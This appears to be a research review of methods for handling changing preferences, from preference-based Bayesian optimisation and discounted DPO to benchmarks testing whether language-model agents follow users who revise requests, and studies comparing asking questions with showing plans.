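The more answers a plain average includes, the more slowly it responds to a change. If the traveller has said 0.45 five times before changing to 0.65, the average doesn't favour A until they have said 0.65 eight times. If each answer instead counts 70% as much as the one after it, three new answers are enough. But however many answers the traveller gives, the result of this faster rule is never steadier than a plain average of about six answers.

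### Preference-based Bayesian optimisation

A more flexible approach is to treat each answer as evidence about what the person wants. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best value of something that takes a lot of time, money or effort to measure. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) includes cases where each measurement requires an answer from a person, so the program has to limit the number of questions. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) uses comparisons between pairs of outcomes.

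The first is a probabilistic model of the person's value function. Lin and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which gives every possible outcome an estimated value and a margin of uncertainty, and usually gives similar outcomes similar values. A simpler model is enough for the three trips. Suppose the traveller's weight on cheapness is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and each is equally likely at the start.

The second part is the likelihood, a formula for how probable each answer would be if a given value function were correct. If two outcomes have values *g*₁ and *g*₂, the chance that the person picks the first is

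Φ((*g*₁ − *g*₂) / (√2 × λ)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two values are the same. The number λ represents how noisy the answers are. The formula is similar to the Bradley-Terry model.

After each answer, the program multiplies the probability of every candidate weight by the likelihood of that answer, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The table shows what happens if the traveller picks A over B and then B over A, with √2 × λ set to 1.

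| Weight on cheapness | Best trip | At the start | After picking A | After also picking B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | C | 33% | 2% | 7% |
| 0.5 | B | 33% | 27% | 55% |
| 0.7 | A | 33% | 71% | 38% |

The model can still handle the contradiction. A weight of 0.5 becomes the most probable, because A and B are closest in value at that weight and a reversal is most likely there.

The third part is a rule for choosing the next comparison. Lin and colleagues choose the one whose answer is expected to improve the program's recommendation the most. In the example, the program would first recommend B, which has an expected value of 6.5. Comparing A with C would raise the expected value of its recommendation by 0.29, A with B by 0.18, and B with C by only 0.03. The program should therefore start by asking about the two extremes, A and C, even though B is the favourite.

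This rule is hard to compute for realistic problems, so Lin and colleagues developed a faster approximation. Their program alternates between asking questions and testing designs. In simulations that included vehicle design, it did better than methods that only compared finished designs and methods that looked for every good compromise. A mistaken model can lead the program to waste tests on the wrong designs, but the decision maker still sees the outcomes of all the designs tested and picks one at the end.

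Quadt and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a decision tree, which people can read. In a car-design example, they built the tree from 12 comparisons made by a simulated user. Three conditions defined its most preferred group of designs: less than 0.07 metres of intrusion into the cabin in a crash, a limit on deceleration and a minimum weight. A real decision maker could read these conditions and notice one they no longer cared about.

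The same study also measured how narrowing a search affects the quality of its solutions, by comparing three preference-based methods with a standard search that ignored preferences. On problems with four objectives, all three improved the average solution by 41% to 48%. But their best solution was worse than the standard search's best, by 7% for the new decision tree, 76% for a Gaussian-process method and 131% for an older tree method. The new tree had the smallest shortfall because it kept a wider range of solutions. The simulated users never changed their minds, so a narrow search can miss the best solution even when preferences are stable.

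### Why a fixed value function turns change into noise

The calculation for the three trips assumes that one weight produced every answer. It multiplies the likelihoods, so the order of the answers makes no difference. Suppose the traveller picks B over A five times and then A over B five times. The model assigns 85% probability to a weight of 0.5 and recommends B, as it would if the ten answers had come in random order.

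Yet the order of the answers is informative. A traveller with a steady weight of 0.5 would pick A five times in a row only about three times in 1,000. If the weight rose from 0.5 to 0.7 after the fifth answer, the full set of answers would be about 130 times as probable as under a steady weight. The change would then be the better explanation even if it had initially seemed 50 times less likely than a steady weight. A model that allows only one fixed weight has to treat the later answers as mistakes.

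*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in training language models. Developers often collect people's comparisons of chatbot responses over long periods. The standard training methods assume that preferences stay the same throughout, so real changes look like errors in the data.

### Making old comparisons count less

Son and colleagues adapt a common training method, direct preference optimisation, so that older comparisons have less influence. Training minimises a loss, which is a measure of how badly the model fits the data. Each comparison normally adds −log *p* to the loss, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the choice that was made. In the new version, each comparison adds

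−γ^(*T* − *t* − 1) × log *p*.

Here *t* is the time of the comparison, *T* is the present, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A comparison from the latest time step has a weight of 1. If γ is 0.95, a comparison made 20 steps earlier has a weight of 0.36, and one made 50 steps earlier has a weight of 0.08. If γ were 1, every comparison would count equally.

The researchers first tested this on artificial data with 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. Discounting beat the standard method. A sliding window, which ignores everything before a cutoff, did about as well as discounting, but only after more training.

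The researchers then trained Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023. In one test, the preferences in the training data moved gradually from survey answers in the United States to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil. With discounting, the model predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for standard methods. In other tests, they switched between two automatic scoring systems. The advantage of discounting reached about 20 percentage points when the switch came late and affected most of the comparisons. When preferences didn't change, discounting did as well as the standard methods.

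In one of these datasets, however, the researchers set γ with a formula that used the date of the change, which a program searching for a trip wouldn't have. Results on the artificial data hardly depended on γ between 0.5 and 0.9, but the tests with Llama 2 used thousands of comparisons. A traveller may give only ten, and heavy discounting would leave just two or three with much weight.

Discounting also appears in interactive search. Shavarani and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm, BC-EMOA, that gives old examples less weight and keeps its candidate solutions varied. More recently, *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) weights each comparison in language-model training by its turn in the conversation.

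### Forgetting only what has changed

A person who changes their mind about one thing usually keeps their other preferences. If a traveller becomes more willing to pay for comfort, their earlier remarks about night trains probably still hold. An algorithm that gives all older answers less weight would discount those remarks along with the outdated ones about comfort.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a program designed to forget selectively. The program chooses which of several chatbot responses to show a user, who then rates that response. It keeps a running average of its errors in predicting each user's ratings. When a new error is larger than that average, the program becomes less certain about the features of the response it just showed, but not about unrelated features. It also explores more for users whose ratings it predicts badly.

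They tested it on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models, and simulated a moderate change in preferences. The program scored 4.0 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than always choosing the response with the best predicted rating. It beat sliding windows and discounting by 3 to 10 points. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always choosing the response predicted to be best.

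The latest error makes up 70% of the running average, so the program reacts after a single surprising rating, and one careless rating can trigger the same reaction as a real change in preference. The mechanism fired in about 40% of interactions, so it is better to think of it as a way to adjust confidence than as a reliable detector of changed minds. Its good results also came from a stream of ratings by many users, and a single planning session would provide much less data.

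*Time-Aware Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) simulates gradually changing priorities in a search for molecules. Each molecule's overall value is a weighted combination of several property scores, and the researchers let the weights drift smoothly during the search. Nobody stated a preference in this test, so it shows how to model changing priorities but not how to recognise them from a person's answers.

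### Detecting a change during a search

Shavarani and colleagues compared three ways to handle old answers in the simulations described in the previous section, where preferences changed in the third of nine rounds. One version of their program kept every ranking the simulated user had given. Another used only the latest ranking. A third kept every ranking until it detected a change in preferences, then discarded the old ones.

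To detect a change, the program identifies which objectives seem to explain the latest ranking of five solutions. If these include an objective it is not currently optimising, it treats this as a change in preferences, adds the objective and starts again with the latest ranking.

Using only the latest ranking gave the worst results at every strength of change, even when the old and new preferences were completely different. Five ranked solutions are probably too few to learn a value function from, so constantly discarding older rankings does more harm than good. Discarding rankings only after detecting a change gave the best final solutions. This advantage was less consistent earlier in the search, and keeping every ranking seems to have worked better in some rounds when the change was weak or absent.

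This detector would miss the traveller's change from 0.45 to 0.65, because cheapness and comfort matter both before and after, so no new objective appears. It would also miss a traveller who stopped caring about comfort altogether, because the remaining objective is already part of the search. The method suits someone who starts to care about something new, such as carbon emissions, provided the program can already measure it.

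When the detector fires, the program discards every old ranking, including those that still match what the person wants. Shavarani and colleagues suggest that future versions keep the compatible ones. If the person has given only a few answers, the program could show them those answers and ask which still apply.

### Keeping discarded solutions

Even if a program correctly updates its model, it may no longer have the solutions the person now wants. Shavarani and colleagues describe a program by Taylor and colleagues that uses an archive of good solutions kept outside the group it is currently improving. When preferences change, the program finds archived solutions near the new region of interest and adds them to the current group.

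In the previous section, the search dropped the overnight coach because an early answer seemed to rule it out. Unlike a shortlist, an archive would keep the coach even though the traveller had never seen it, so the search could bring it back when the traveller's weight on cheapness rose to 0.80.

Quadt and colleagues keep an archive of solutions that is twice the size of the current group and spread over the whole range of good compromises. When the preferred region moves, the program combines the archive with the current group. The archive also lets the program ask about solutions outside the current preferred region. But their main experiments used simulated users with fixed value functions, so the results don't show how much faster a search recovers from a change when it has an archive.

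An archive uses computer memory but doesn't require more answers from the person. However, it can only return solutions the program has already found. If the search has never explored cheap overnight travel, it will have to start looking for such trips after the traveller's priorities change.

### Artificial decision makers

Researchers test most of these methods with simulated users, often called artificial decision makers, partly because the tests can require more searches than people could complete. Shavarani and colleagues tested more than 100,000 combinations of settings and ran each 40 times, for a total of over four million searches. People also learn about a problem the first time they solve it, so if they try a second method on the same problem, what they learned can affect the comparison.

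The simplest artificial decision maker ranks solutions with a hidden value function. Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021), in *An Artificial Decision Maker*, designed one that has no such function and sets targets in two phases. While exploring, it set each new target in the area where the competing algorithms had found the fewest solutions. While refining, it chose the area with the most solutions and set increasingly demanding targets there. The main experiments used four rounds of exploring and three of refining.

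Its targets move, and they settle in an area because the algorithms found many solutions there, whereas a traveller might settle on an area because they like the trips. The moving targets don't represent a change of mind, but they are useful for testing whether an algorithm can follow them.

In *Machine Learning-Based Decision-Maker For Benchmarking Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Procedures*, Yadav and Deb (2026) use two neural networks to simulate a decision-maker. Given a solution, the first classifies each objective as one that should improve, stay about the same or get worse. The second sets limits on how far the objectives should move. The researchers train the networks around a target solution, and a search succeeds if it ends with every objective at an acceptable level. They add a small random variation to the limits to imitate human imprecision. Since the target stays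 fixed, an algorithm that ignored real changes of preference could still get a perfect score.

The choice of simulated user can also change which method performs best. In the experiments by Quadt and colleagues, the older tree method found the best solutions on average when the simulated user judged each solution by its worst weighted shortfall. It found the worst solutions on average when the user was nearly indifferent over a wide middle range of results but strongly disliked poor results on any objective.

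Adding biases to the simulation helps only if they resemble real ones. Quadt and colleagues added normally distributed random errors and found all three methods fairly robust. But their own model assumes normally distributed errors, so the test favours it. An anchored traveller's errors all point the same way, so more questions of the same kind would make the program more confident in the wrong weight.

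Simulated changes also tend to follow a schedule. Shavarani and colleagues changed the preferences in round three regardless of what the program had shown, and Son and colleagues changed them at set times. Real people often revise a preference because of a particular option they see. Two algorithms that show different trips could therefore change the same traveller's preferences in different ways, while a simulated user's scheduled change would be the same under both.

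## Can language-model agents follow a person who changes their mind?

Language-model agents can only partly follow a person who changes their mind. In two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from 2026, language models usually solved fewer tasks when the request changed during the conversation than when they got the final version at the start. Giving them an accurate summary of the current request recovered only part of the loss. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated users, so it shows how well agents keep up with changes, not how often people change their minds.

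The previous section's rules for combining answers rely on the program having recorded each answer correctly. An agent that works from a conversation must first turn the person's remarks into a specification, the list of conditions that limit the planner's search. If a traveller says they are bringing a child and later decides to go alone, the agent has to remove from the specification both the child and the family room it chose because of the child.

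### Replaced and withdrawn requests

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) introduce IntentFlux, a benchmark that tests whether outdated parts of a request still affect an agent's answer. They started with tasks that have a standard way of marking the answer, such as writing code, solving maths problems and querying databases. They split each task into requirements and turned it into a conversation in which a language model plays the user. The simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements until only the original task is left, so the researchers can still mark the answer in the usual way.

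The conversations contain two kinds of outdated information. Sometimes the user gives a plausible detail and later replaces it, such as by asking for a program in one programming language and then in another. Other times the user adds a condition and later drops it. The researchers included these conditions only if obeying them after they were dropped would change the answer's score. At the end, the user asks for the answer without repeating the current requirements.

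The researchers ran the same 627 tasks at three levels of difficulty, using the model Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Average per task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details later replaced | 0.95 | 1.71 | 2.24 |
| Conditions later withdrawn | 0.61 | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| Score (0 to 1) | 0.476 | 0.419 | 0.384 |

The score fell by about a fifth from easy to hard. It fell most on one set of programming tasks, from 0.582 to 0.273. It rose slightly, from 0.657 to 0.705, on tasks where the model had to call a software tool with the right settings.

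The hard conversations were also much longer, averaging 37 turns compared with 13 for the easy ones. To check whether length was the problem, Zhang and colleagues tested another model, Qwen3.5-122B, on a smaller set of 125 tasks in three forms. It scored 0.778 when it got the whole task in a single message, 0.734 when many neutral turns followed that message, and 0.469 in equally long conversations where the requirements changed. Length alone therefore explains little of the loss. However, some of the gap may come from receiving the task in pieces, because requirements could be added later in the conversations with changes but not in the neutral ones.

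All eight models in the main comparison had the same problem. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59.2% of the 125 tasks when it got the final request directly, but 34.4% in the easy conversations and 18.4% in the hard ones. The other seven models solved between 19% and 26% in the hard conversations. Stronger models released since then may do better.

### What a record of the current request can fix

Zhang and colleagues also built StateForge, a program that keeps a list of what the user currently wants. After each message, a language model updates the list, deleting requirements the user has replaced or withdrawn and any conclusions that depended on them. In the travel example, it would remove both the child and the family room from the list. The agent receives the updated list just before it answers.

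The table compares StateForge with other ways of giving Qwen3.5-122B the same tasks, at medium difficulty where there was a conversation.

| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Only the final request, in one message | 0.778 |
| The conversation and the correct final request | 0.549 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| A conversation shortened by a tool called OpenHarness | 0.392 |
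| The conversation alone | 0.367 |
| A conversation shortened by running summaries | 0.354 |

StateForge raised the score by 0.100 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.171). Shortening the conversation helped little or not at all, perhaps because a summary can keep both the old detail and the new one without making clear which still applies.

Even with the correct final request, the model scored 0.229 lower when it was also given the whole conversation than when it was given that request alone. Old remarks may therefore distract a model even when it has an accurate list of what the user wants. Starting a new conversation with only the current request could avoid this, but the agent would lose everything useful it had learned.

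The list may not need to be as elaborate as StateForge's. In a second run, StateForge scored 0.428 and a plain recap of the conversation scored 0.441, a difference too small to show that either works better.

A recap from the user can also help. In another test, an agent handled 100 tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel. It averaged 0.697 in partial credit when the request never changed and 0.594 when it did. Having the simulated user repeat the final request at the end raised the average to 0.720. But the recap did not increase the share of tasks the agent fully completed, which was 19% in all three cases.

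### Changing a detail or changing the task

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) distinguishes three ways a conversation can develop. The user may reveal a new detail, revise an old one or switch to a related task. For example, someone looking for a restaurant in New York might mention that they are vegan, change the area to Brooklyn or ask the agent to book a table.

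The researchers built each conversation backwards from a task with a known answer, which became the last request. They then invented earlier details and tasks that could plausibly have led to it. The next table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT 5.5 solved. Each kind of change happened twice per conversation, so the last row involves six changes.

| | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
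|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Details revealed gradually | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Revising a detail lowered scores only slightly. Switching tasks lowered them more in maths and database queries, while in web search the largest drop came from revealing details gradually. There were only 50 software tasks, so a difference of two percentage points there represents a single task.

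When the researchers asked GPT 5.1, an earlier model, to state the user's current request after each turn of the maths conversations, it was right 96% of the time in conversations with two revisions and 82% in those with two switches. An agent may therefore be better at following a traveller who changes the date than one who has been comparing trips and now wants a visa application.

IntentFlux produced larger losses, possibly because its conversations were longer and included conditions the user later withdrew. The studies also used different mixes of tasks, so they don't show which difference mattered most.

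Some of the worst results may be due mostly to limits on how many actions a model could take, rather than to misunderstanding. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero on software repair, where it often used up its limit of 100 actions per turn, mostly by searching through files. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%, but the researchers gave it a limit of 200.

As in IntentFlux, accurate reminders helped only partly. When Tack and colleagues repeated the correct current request at every turn, GPT 5.5 solved 75% of database queries with task switches, up from 65% without the reminders but below the 80% it solved when given the whole task at once.

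### Preferences that come out one at a time

A person may also seem to change their mind when they are only mentioning something they wanted all along. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 307 household tasks, each with a hidden list of conditions. At the middle level of difficulty, the list has about 20 conditions on what the home contains and 22 on what the user likes. The agent proposes a plan, and a simulated user reveals only the conditions that the plan breaks.

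For example, an agent asked to get the wrinkles out of a suit might suggest ironing it. The user could reply that they have no iron at home, or that they worry about using very hot tools. The agent then tries again, and succeeds only if its new plan meets every condition and scores well for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety.

The best of the ten models, GPT-5, succeeded on 67.75% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro met all the conditions on 91% of tasks but succeeded on only 35%, because many of its plans were poor in other ways. Across the ten models, agents broke user conditions they already knew about an average of 0.5 times per task, compared with 0.3 times for conditions on the home.

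Adding a list of all the known conditions to every message typically improved agents' compliance with them by 5% to 15%. But for three of the four models tested, the success rate rose by less than 3%. Forgetting conditions is therefore only part of the problem, because an agent can remember them all and still fail to find a plan that works.

Agents may also give too much weight to the latest remark. When Liu and colleagues told models which aspects of a plan had scored badly and let them revise it, the success rate rose by about 10%, but the share of plans that met every condition fell by roughly 20% to 40%. While fixing these aspects, the models often broke conditions that their earlier plans had met.

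Nobody changes their mind in AdaPlanBench, because the hidden conditions stay the same throughout. AdaPlanBench resembles the MeetMate session in which an office worker objected to late meetings only after the program proposed one. IntentFlux and the study by Tack and colleagues do include changed requests, but the researchers planned the changes in advance.

Real people may be harder to follow than these simulated users, since they often hint at a change or leave it unclear which earlier conditions still apply. But they can also look at a plan and point out that it still includes the family room. The simulated user in IntentFlux can't correct such mistakes, because it makes its scheduled changes and then asks for the answer.

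### A misread request in the courier log

An agent can also misread a request that hasn't changed. In the ParetoChat session from the first section, the system kept using a weighted sum to minimise delivery delay until the user explicitly asked for strict priority.

The numbers show why a weighted sum was a poor translation. The system first gave delivery delay a weight of 0.8 and the couriers' travel to pickup points a weight of 0.1, so one minute of delay counted as much as eight minutes of travel. Another plan had three minutes less delay but 35 minutes more travel, almost 12 extra minutes for each minute saved. If the optimiser adds up the weighted minutes, it will reject that plan with these weights. When the system changed the weights to 0.9 and 0.05, one minute of delay counted as much as 18 minutes of travel, and the optimiser chose the plan.

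Someone who wants the lowest possible delay would accept the extra travel whatever the ratio, and strict priority expresses this directly. But in this case it produced a slightly worse plan, with the same delivery delay but ten minutes of pickup delay instead of four. This could happen because the company's optimiser doesn't guarantee the best solution.

Ceyhan also reports a session from another city, with 349 orders instead of 449. The system interpreted similar requests differently in the two logs.

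| Session | What the user asked to minimise | How the system set the search |
|---|---|---|
| 349 orders | Delivery delay | Strict priority |
| 349 orders | Pickup travel | Weight of 1.0, with 0.1 for each of the others |
| 449 orders | Pickup travel | Strict priority |
| 449 orders | Delivery delay, first two requests | Weight of 0.8, with 0.1 for each of the others |
| 449 orders | Delivery delay, third request | Weight of 0.9, with 0.05 for each of the others |
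| 449 orders | Pickup delay | Strict priority |

The user had asked for the minimum delivery delay in both cities, but an analyst who saw only the settings might conclude that the user would not compromise on delay in one city but was willing to in the other.

Ceyhan plans to use such logs to infer what decision makers want, and then to supply those preferences to the software that assigns couriers in real time, so a misreading could affect thousands of later deliveries. The logs keep the user's words, so an analyst can check whether the request changed or only the settings did. During the session, the agent should treat a repeated request as a sign that it may have misunderstood, since people rarely repeat themselves once they have what they asked for.

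### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command for prioritising and reconciling the instructions its models receive. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the chain includes the *Model Spec* itself and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users.

Such a ranking is most useful when instructions come from different people. If an employer limits a travel agent to €300 per trip, an employee who decides that comfort matters more can't remove the limit by saying so.

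Two instructions from the same person have equal rank. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition of the spec, summarises the order of priority within a rank as explicit instructions before implicit ones, and then later ones before earlier ones. By that rule, a traveller who has banned night trains can lift the ban by saying that night trains are now fine. A later remark that it would be nice to save on hotels wouldn't lift it, because the ban was explicit and the remark only hints at a change.

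Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures. An agent that followed this approach would consider what the traveller was trying to achieve with each statement. That could help when the agent shouldn't simply follow the latest instruction. Suppose the traveller begins by saying, "If I start asking about flights, remind me that I'm trying to fly less." An agent that always obeys the latest instruction would search for flights without giving the reminder. However, the traveller can't easily predict what an agent that relies on judgment will do.

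### When to switch, ask or mention the earlier statement

If the new statement is clear and affects only the next round of the search, the agent should usually switch at once. A mistake would then lead to only one round of unsuitable suggestions, provided the person notices it. They are more likely to notice if the agent briefly says what it changed, such as "I've now allowed night trains." Without that explanation, they may wonder why the suggestions are different.

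Asking for confirmation makes more sense before a step that is hard to undo, such as paying for a ticket or discarding options. It also helps when the agent can't tell whether a new condition replaces an old one or adds to it. But each request takes the person's time and patience, and someone who has to confirm every change may stop reading the questions.

The previous section's example of a traveller whose two answers pointed to different trips shows when a question is worth asking. The table averages the losses calculated there from switching to trip A after a slip and from keeping trip B after a real change.

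| Chance that the change is real | Average loss from switching | Average loss from keeping B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 61% | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.50 |

If the traveller would answer correctly, asking removes the smaller of the two losses. Asking therefore helps most at about 61%, where it saves a third of a point. At 90% it saves less than a tenth, so the agent should switch without asking unless the question is almost no trouble. If the next step is a payment, a wrong guess costs more, so the case for asking is stronger.

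An agent can help by reminding people of earlier preferences they may have forgotten. If a traveller who ruled out night trains now asks for the cheapest trip, and that trip is a night train, the agent could point out the conflict and also show the cheapest daytime trip. The traveller can then decide whether they still want to avoid night trains.

But a reminder can also pressure people to be consistent. In the EvalGen study, one participant marked an output as bad without believing it was, just to match their earlier marks. A traveller who hears "but you said you hated night trains" might similarly drop a change they want. A neutral reminder that presents both options should reduce this risk, though some people may still feel they have to justify themselves.

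An agent can mention an earlier statement only if it has kept it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *EvoArena* that a memory holding only the latest state can lose earlier rules that still apply in other circumstances. A traveller who has ruled out night trains might accept one to get to a funeral and still expect the agent to avoid them for their next holiday. Their remedy, EvoMem, records what the memory contained before and after each change, along with the reason and evidence for the change. It improved average performance by only 1.5% on their own tests, which covered software and computer workflows as well as people's preferences. The gains on preferences were stronger for questions about how a preference had developed over time, which an agent needs to know to tell a one-off exception from a lasting change.

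## Do people reveal more lasting preferences when asked or when shown plans?

We don't know yet. An agent finds more acceptable plans by showing people concrete plans than by asking them narrow questions, but the best evidence for this comes from simulated users whose preferences never change. The studies below that involve real people report how well they chose or how satisfied they were at the time, not whether they still wanted the same things later.

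### Why a minimum rating can fail

Suppose a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8. One restaurant is rated 3.8 and charges €40 for a meal, and another is rated 3.5 and charges €18. If a tenth of a rating point is worth €3 to the traveller, the second restaurant is €9 worse on quality but €22 cheaper. The traveller would prefer the second restaurant, but a planner that follows the request won't show it to them.

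The traveller couldn't have solved this by giving a lower minimum. A minimum of 3.5 would also let in a €40 restaurant rated 3.5, which they would like less than the first one. The lowest rating they would accept depends on the prices, which they don't know until they see some restaurants.

In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) connect a similar example to older research on decision-making. People tend to state requirements as separate limits, and failing any one of them rules out an option. When they judge a whole option, though, they let a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another.

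The traveller might give the same minimum of 3.8 if asked again a week later. That answer would pass a test-retest check but still be a poor guide to where they want to eat. A stated preference can last without being complete, so a method that uncovers more of what people want doesn't necessarily get more lasting answers.

### Reacting to examples

Researchers who build recommendation systems studied this problem long before language models could plan trips. In example-critiquing, a program shows a few options and the user says what is wrong with them, such as "too far from the centre". The program adds the criticism to its model of the user's preferences and shows new options. Viappiani, Faltings and colleagues explain in *Stimulating Preference Expression using Suggestions* that users often don't know how to state their preferences in the language a system allows.

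*Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (Viappiani et al., 2006) compared example-critiquing with ordinary search forms in a study with real users. Example-critiquing achieved almost three times the decision accuracy, which generally means how often people find the option they like best, and took only slightly more effort. The student housing website from an earlier section also used example-critiquing. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* reports that adding suggestions to such a tool can raise the chance of finding the best option by up to 78%, based on tests with simulated and real users.

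A search form is a weak baseline because, unlike a chatbot, it can't ask follow-up questions. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a preference will last. Someone might find the right flat by complaining about a dark kitchen, then not care about kitchens the following week.

### How ReSHAPE works

Zhang and colleagues studied a step they call ReSHAPE, which comes between a person's request and the planner's search. They used 88 travel and 87 shopping requests from existing benchmarks. Each request has a fixed part, such as the destination and dates, and an initial specification with conditions such as a minimum rating. An agent talks to a simulated user and revises the specification. A separate planner, which can't talk to the user, then looks for a plan that fits the revised specification.

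The simulated user has a hidden value function with six preferences, and those of high importance count three times as much as those of low importance. A plan gains value when it exceeds the user's expectations and loses value when it falls short. Values run from −1 to 1 before a penalty for going over budget. The user accepts a plan if it meets one non-negotiable condition and its value is no more than 0.05 below that of the best plan the initial specification allows.

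The agent can write trade-offs of the form "A, or a weaker version of A together with B" into the specification. For example, the traveller might accept restaurants rated at least 3.8, or at least 3.3 if meals cost less than $30 on average. The researchers gave every simulated user one trade-off that they would accept but hadn't mentioned. The reference specification is the initial specification plus this trade-off.

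Two measures describe how good a specification is. Recall is the share of acceptable plans that it lets in, and precision is the share of the plans it lets in that are acceptable. In both, a plan counts more the further its value is from the border between acceptance and rejection, so borderline plans hardly matter. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

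The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. A specification with no conditions allows every plan and so has perfect recall, but its F1 score is close to zero because almost all of those plans are bad.

The table gives the results for travel, as percentages. The last two columns show how often each planner produced a plan the user accepted.

| Specification | Recall | Precision | Accepted, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Accepted, GPT-6 Luna |
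|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 100 | 0.5 | 8 | 11 |
| Initial | 0.8 | 12.5 | 12 | 14 |
| Revised by 14 agents (range) | 5–32 | 5–28 | 10–47 | 10–47 |
| Reference | 53.8 | 26.5 | 55 | 47 |

In travel planning with Gemini, one correct trade-off raised the share of accepted plans from 12% to 55%. In shopping, the share rose from 26% to 38% with Gemini and from 22% to 57% with GPT-6 Luna. The agents' main weakness was low recall. None allowed more than 32% of the acceptable travel plans or 13% of the acceptable shopping plans, while the reference specification allowed over 52% in both.

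The researchers kept only requests where they could find a trade-off that clearly improved on the initial specification. The results therefore show how much a missing trade-off can matter, but not how often people's requests are missing one.

### Asking and showing with the same budget

The 14 travel agents could choose whether to ask questions or show plans, up to a total of ten answers and reactions. Three quarters of their actions were asking questions or checking plans on their own, and only a tenth were showing plans to the user. Agents that showed more plans from outside the current specification had higher recall, but they might have been better agents overall.

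To find out, Zhang and colleagues gave the same model four different sets of instructions and repeated the test with a second model. The table shows the F1 scores for travel, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about preferences | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Revise without consulting the user | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Show one plan at a time | 15.0 | 13.8 |
| Show pairs of plans to test a trade-off | 12.3 | 12.1 |
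| Reference specification | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Showing single plans scored 9.7 points higher than asking with Gemini (95% interval 5.0 to 15.0) and 11.2 points higher with Claude. With Gemini, the whole gain came from recall, which rose from 9.6% to 43.6%, while precision stayed at about 14%. After the user's first reaction, the planner produced an acceptable plan twice as often as it did with the initial specification, and it improved little after about four reactions.

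One task, a three-day trip for two from Newark to Savannah, shows why the questions achieved so little. The request limited restaurants to two kinds of cuisine on average, although the simulated user hardly cared about this and cared a lot about cheap meals. Only three of the 23 restaurants met the limit. When the agent asked about it, the user replied, "I generally prefer places with a lower variety of cuisines." The reply was true, so the agent kept the limit. It asked nine other questions without changing the specification, which still allowed only 20 of the 7.4 million possible plans.

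Another agent showed the user a plan whose restaurants served three cuisines on average, and the user accepted it. After ten such plans, the specification allowed 47,420 plans, of which the user would have accepted 41%. But the agent had only loosened the limits on cuisines and total cost. It never recorded that the user accepted the extra cuisines because the meals were cheap, so the same specification could work badly in a city where restaurants that serve more cuisines are expensive.

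The comparison also put asking at a disadvantage, because the instructions allowed questions about only one feature at a time, and only about which direction the user preferred or how important the feature was. They ruled out questions about trade-offs. A single question such as "Would you accept more cuisines if meals cost half as much?" might have revealed the trade-off, at least if the person could answer without seeing any restaurants. The experiment shows that whole plans reveal more than narrow questions, but it didn't test plans against better questions.

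Showing plans also didn't lead to better final plans than letting the agents choose their own approach. With Gemini as the planner, the user accepted 35% of final plans under the one-at-a-time method and 31% to 36% when Gemini worked freely. With Claude, the user accepted 39% under the one-at-a-time method and 43% to 47% when Claude worked freely. A wider search space helps only until it contains enough good plans for the planner to find one, and after that the bad plans in it do more harm.

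### What 20 people confirmed

Zhang and colleagues checked their simulated user against 20 students. Each student read about six travellers and chose between two plans for each. One plan met the traveller's request, and the other broke a condition but offered something in return, which the traveller wanted in half the cases and didn't care about in the other half.

The students chose the plan outside the request 70% of the time when it offered something the traveller wanted, and 18% of the time when it didn't. Their individual choices matched the simulated user's in 76% of cases (95% interval 66% to 85%). The students disagreed with each other, so no fixed set of answers could have matched more of their choices. Most students agreed with the simulated user in 11 of the 12 situations, and they were evenly split in the other.

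This is good evidence that the trade-offs make sense to people. But the students were choosing for someone else, using a written description that already listed what mattered to that person. They didn't have to work out their own preferences, and no agent questioned them or showed them a series of plans.

The study's main limit, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that its simulated user has fixed preferences. Real people may form preferences as they look at options, judge similar plans inconsistently or settle for something good enough. The study therefore shows that an agent can discover more preferences by showing plans, but it doesn't show that those preferences are more stable.

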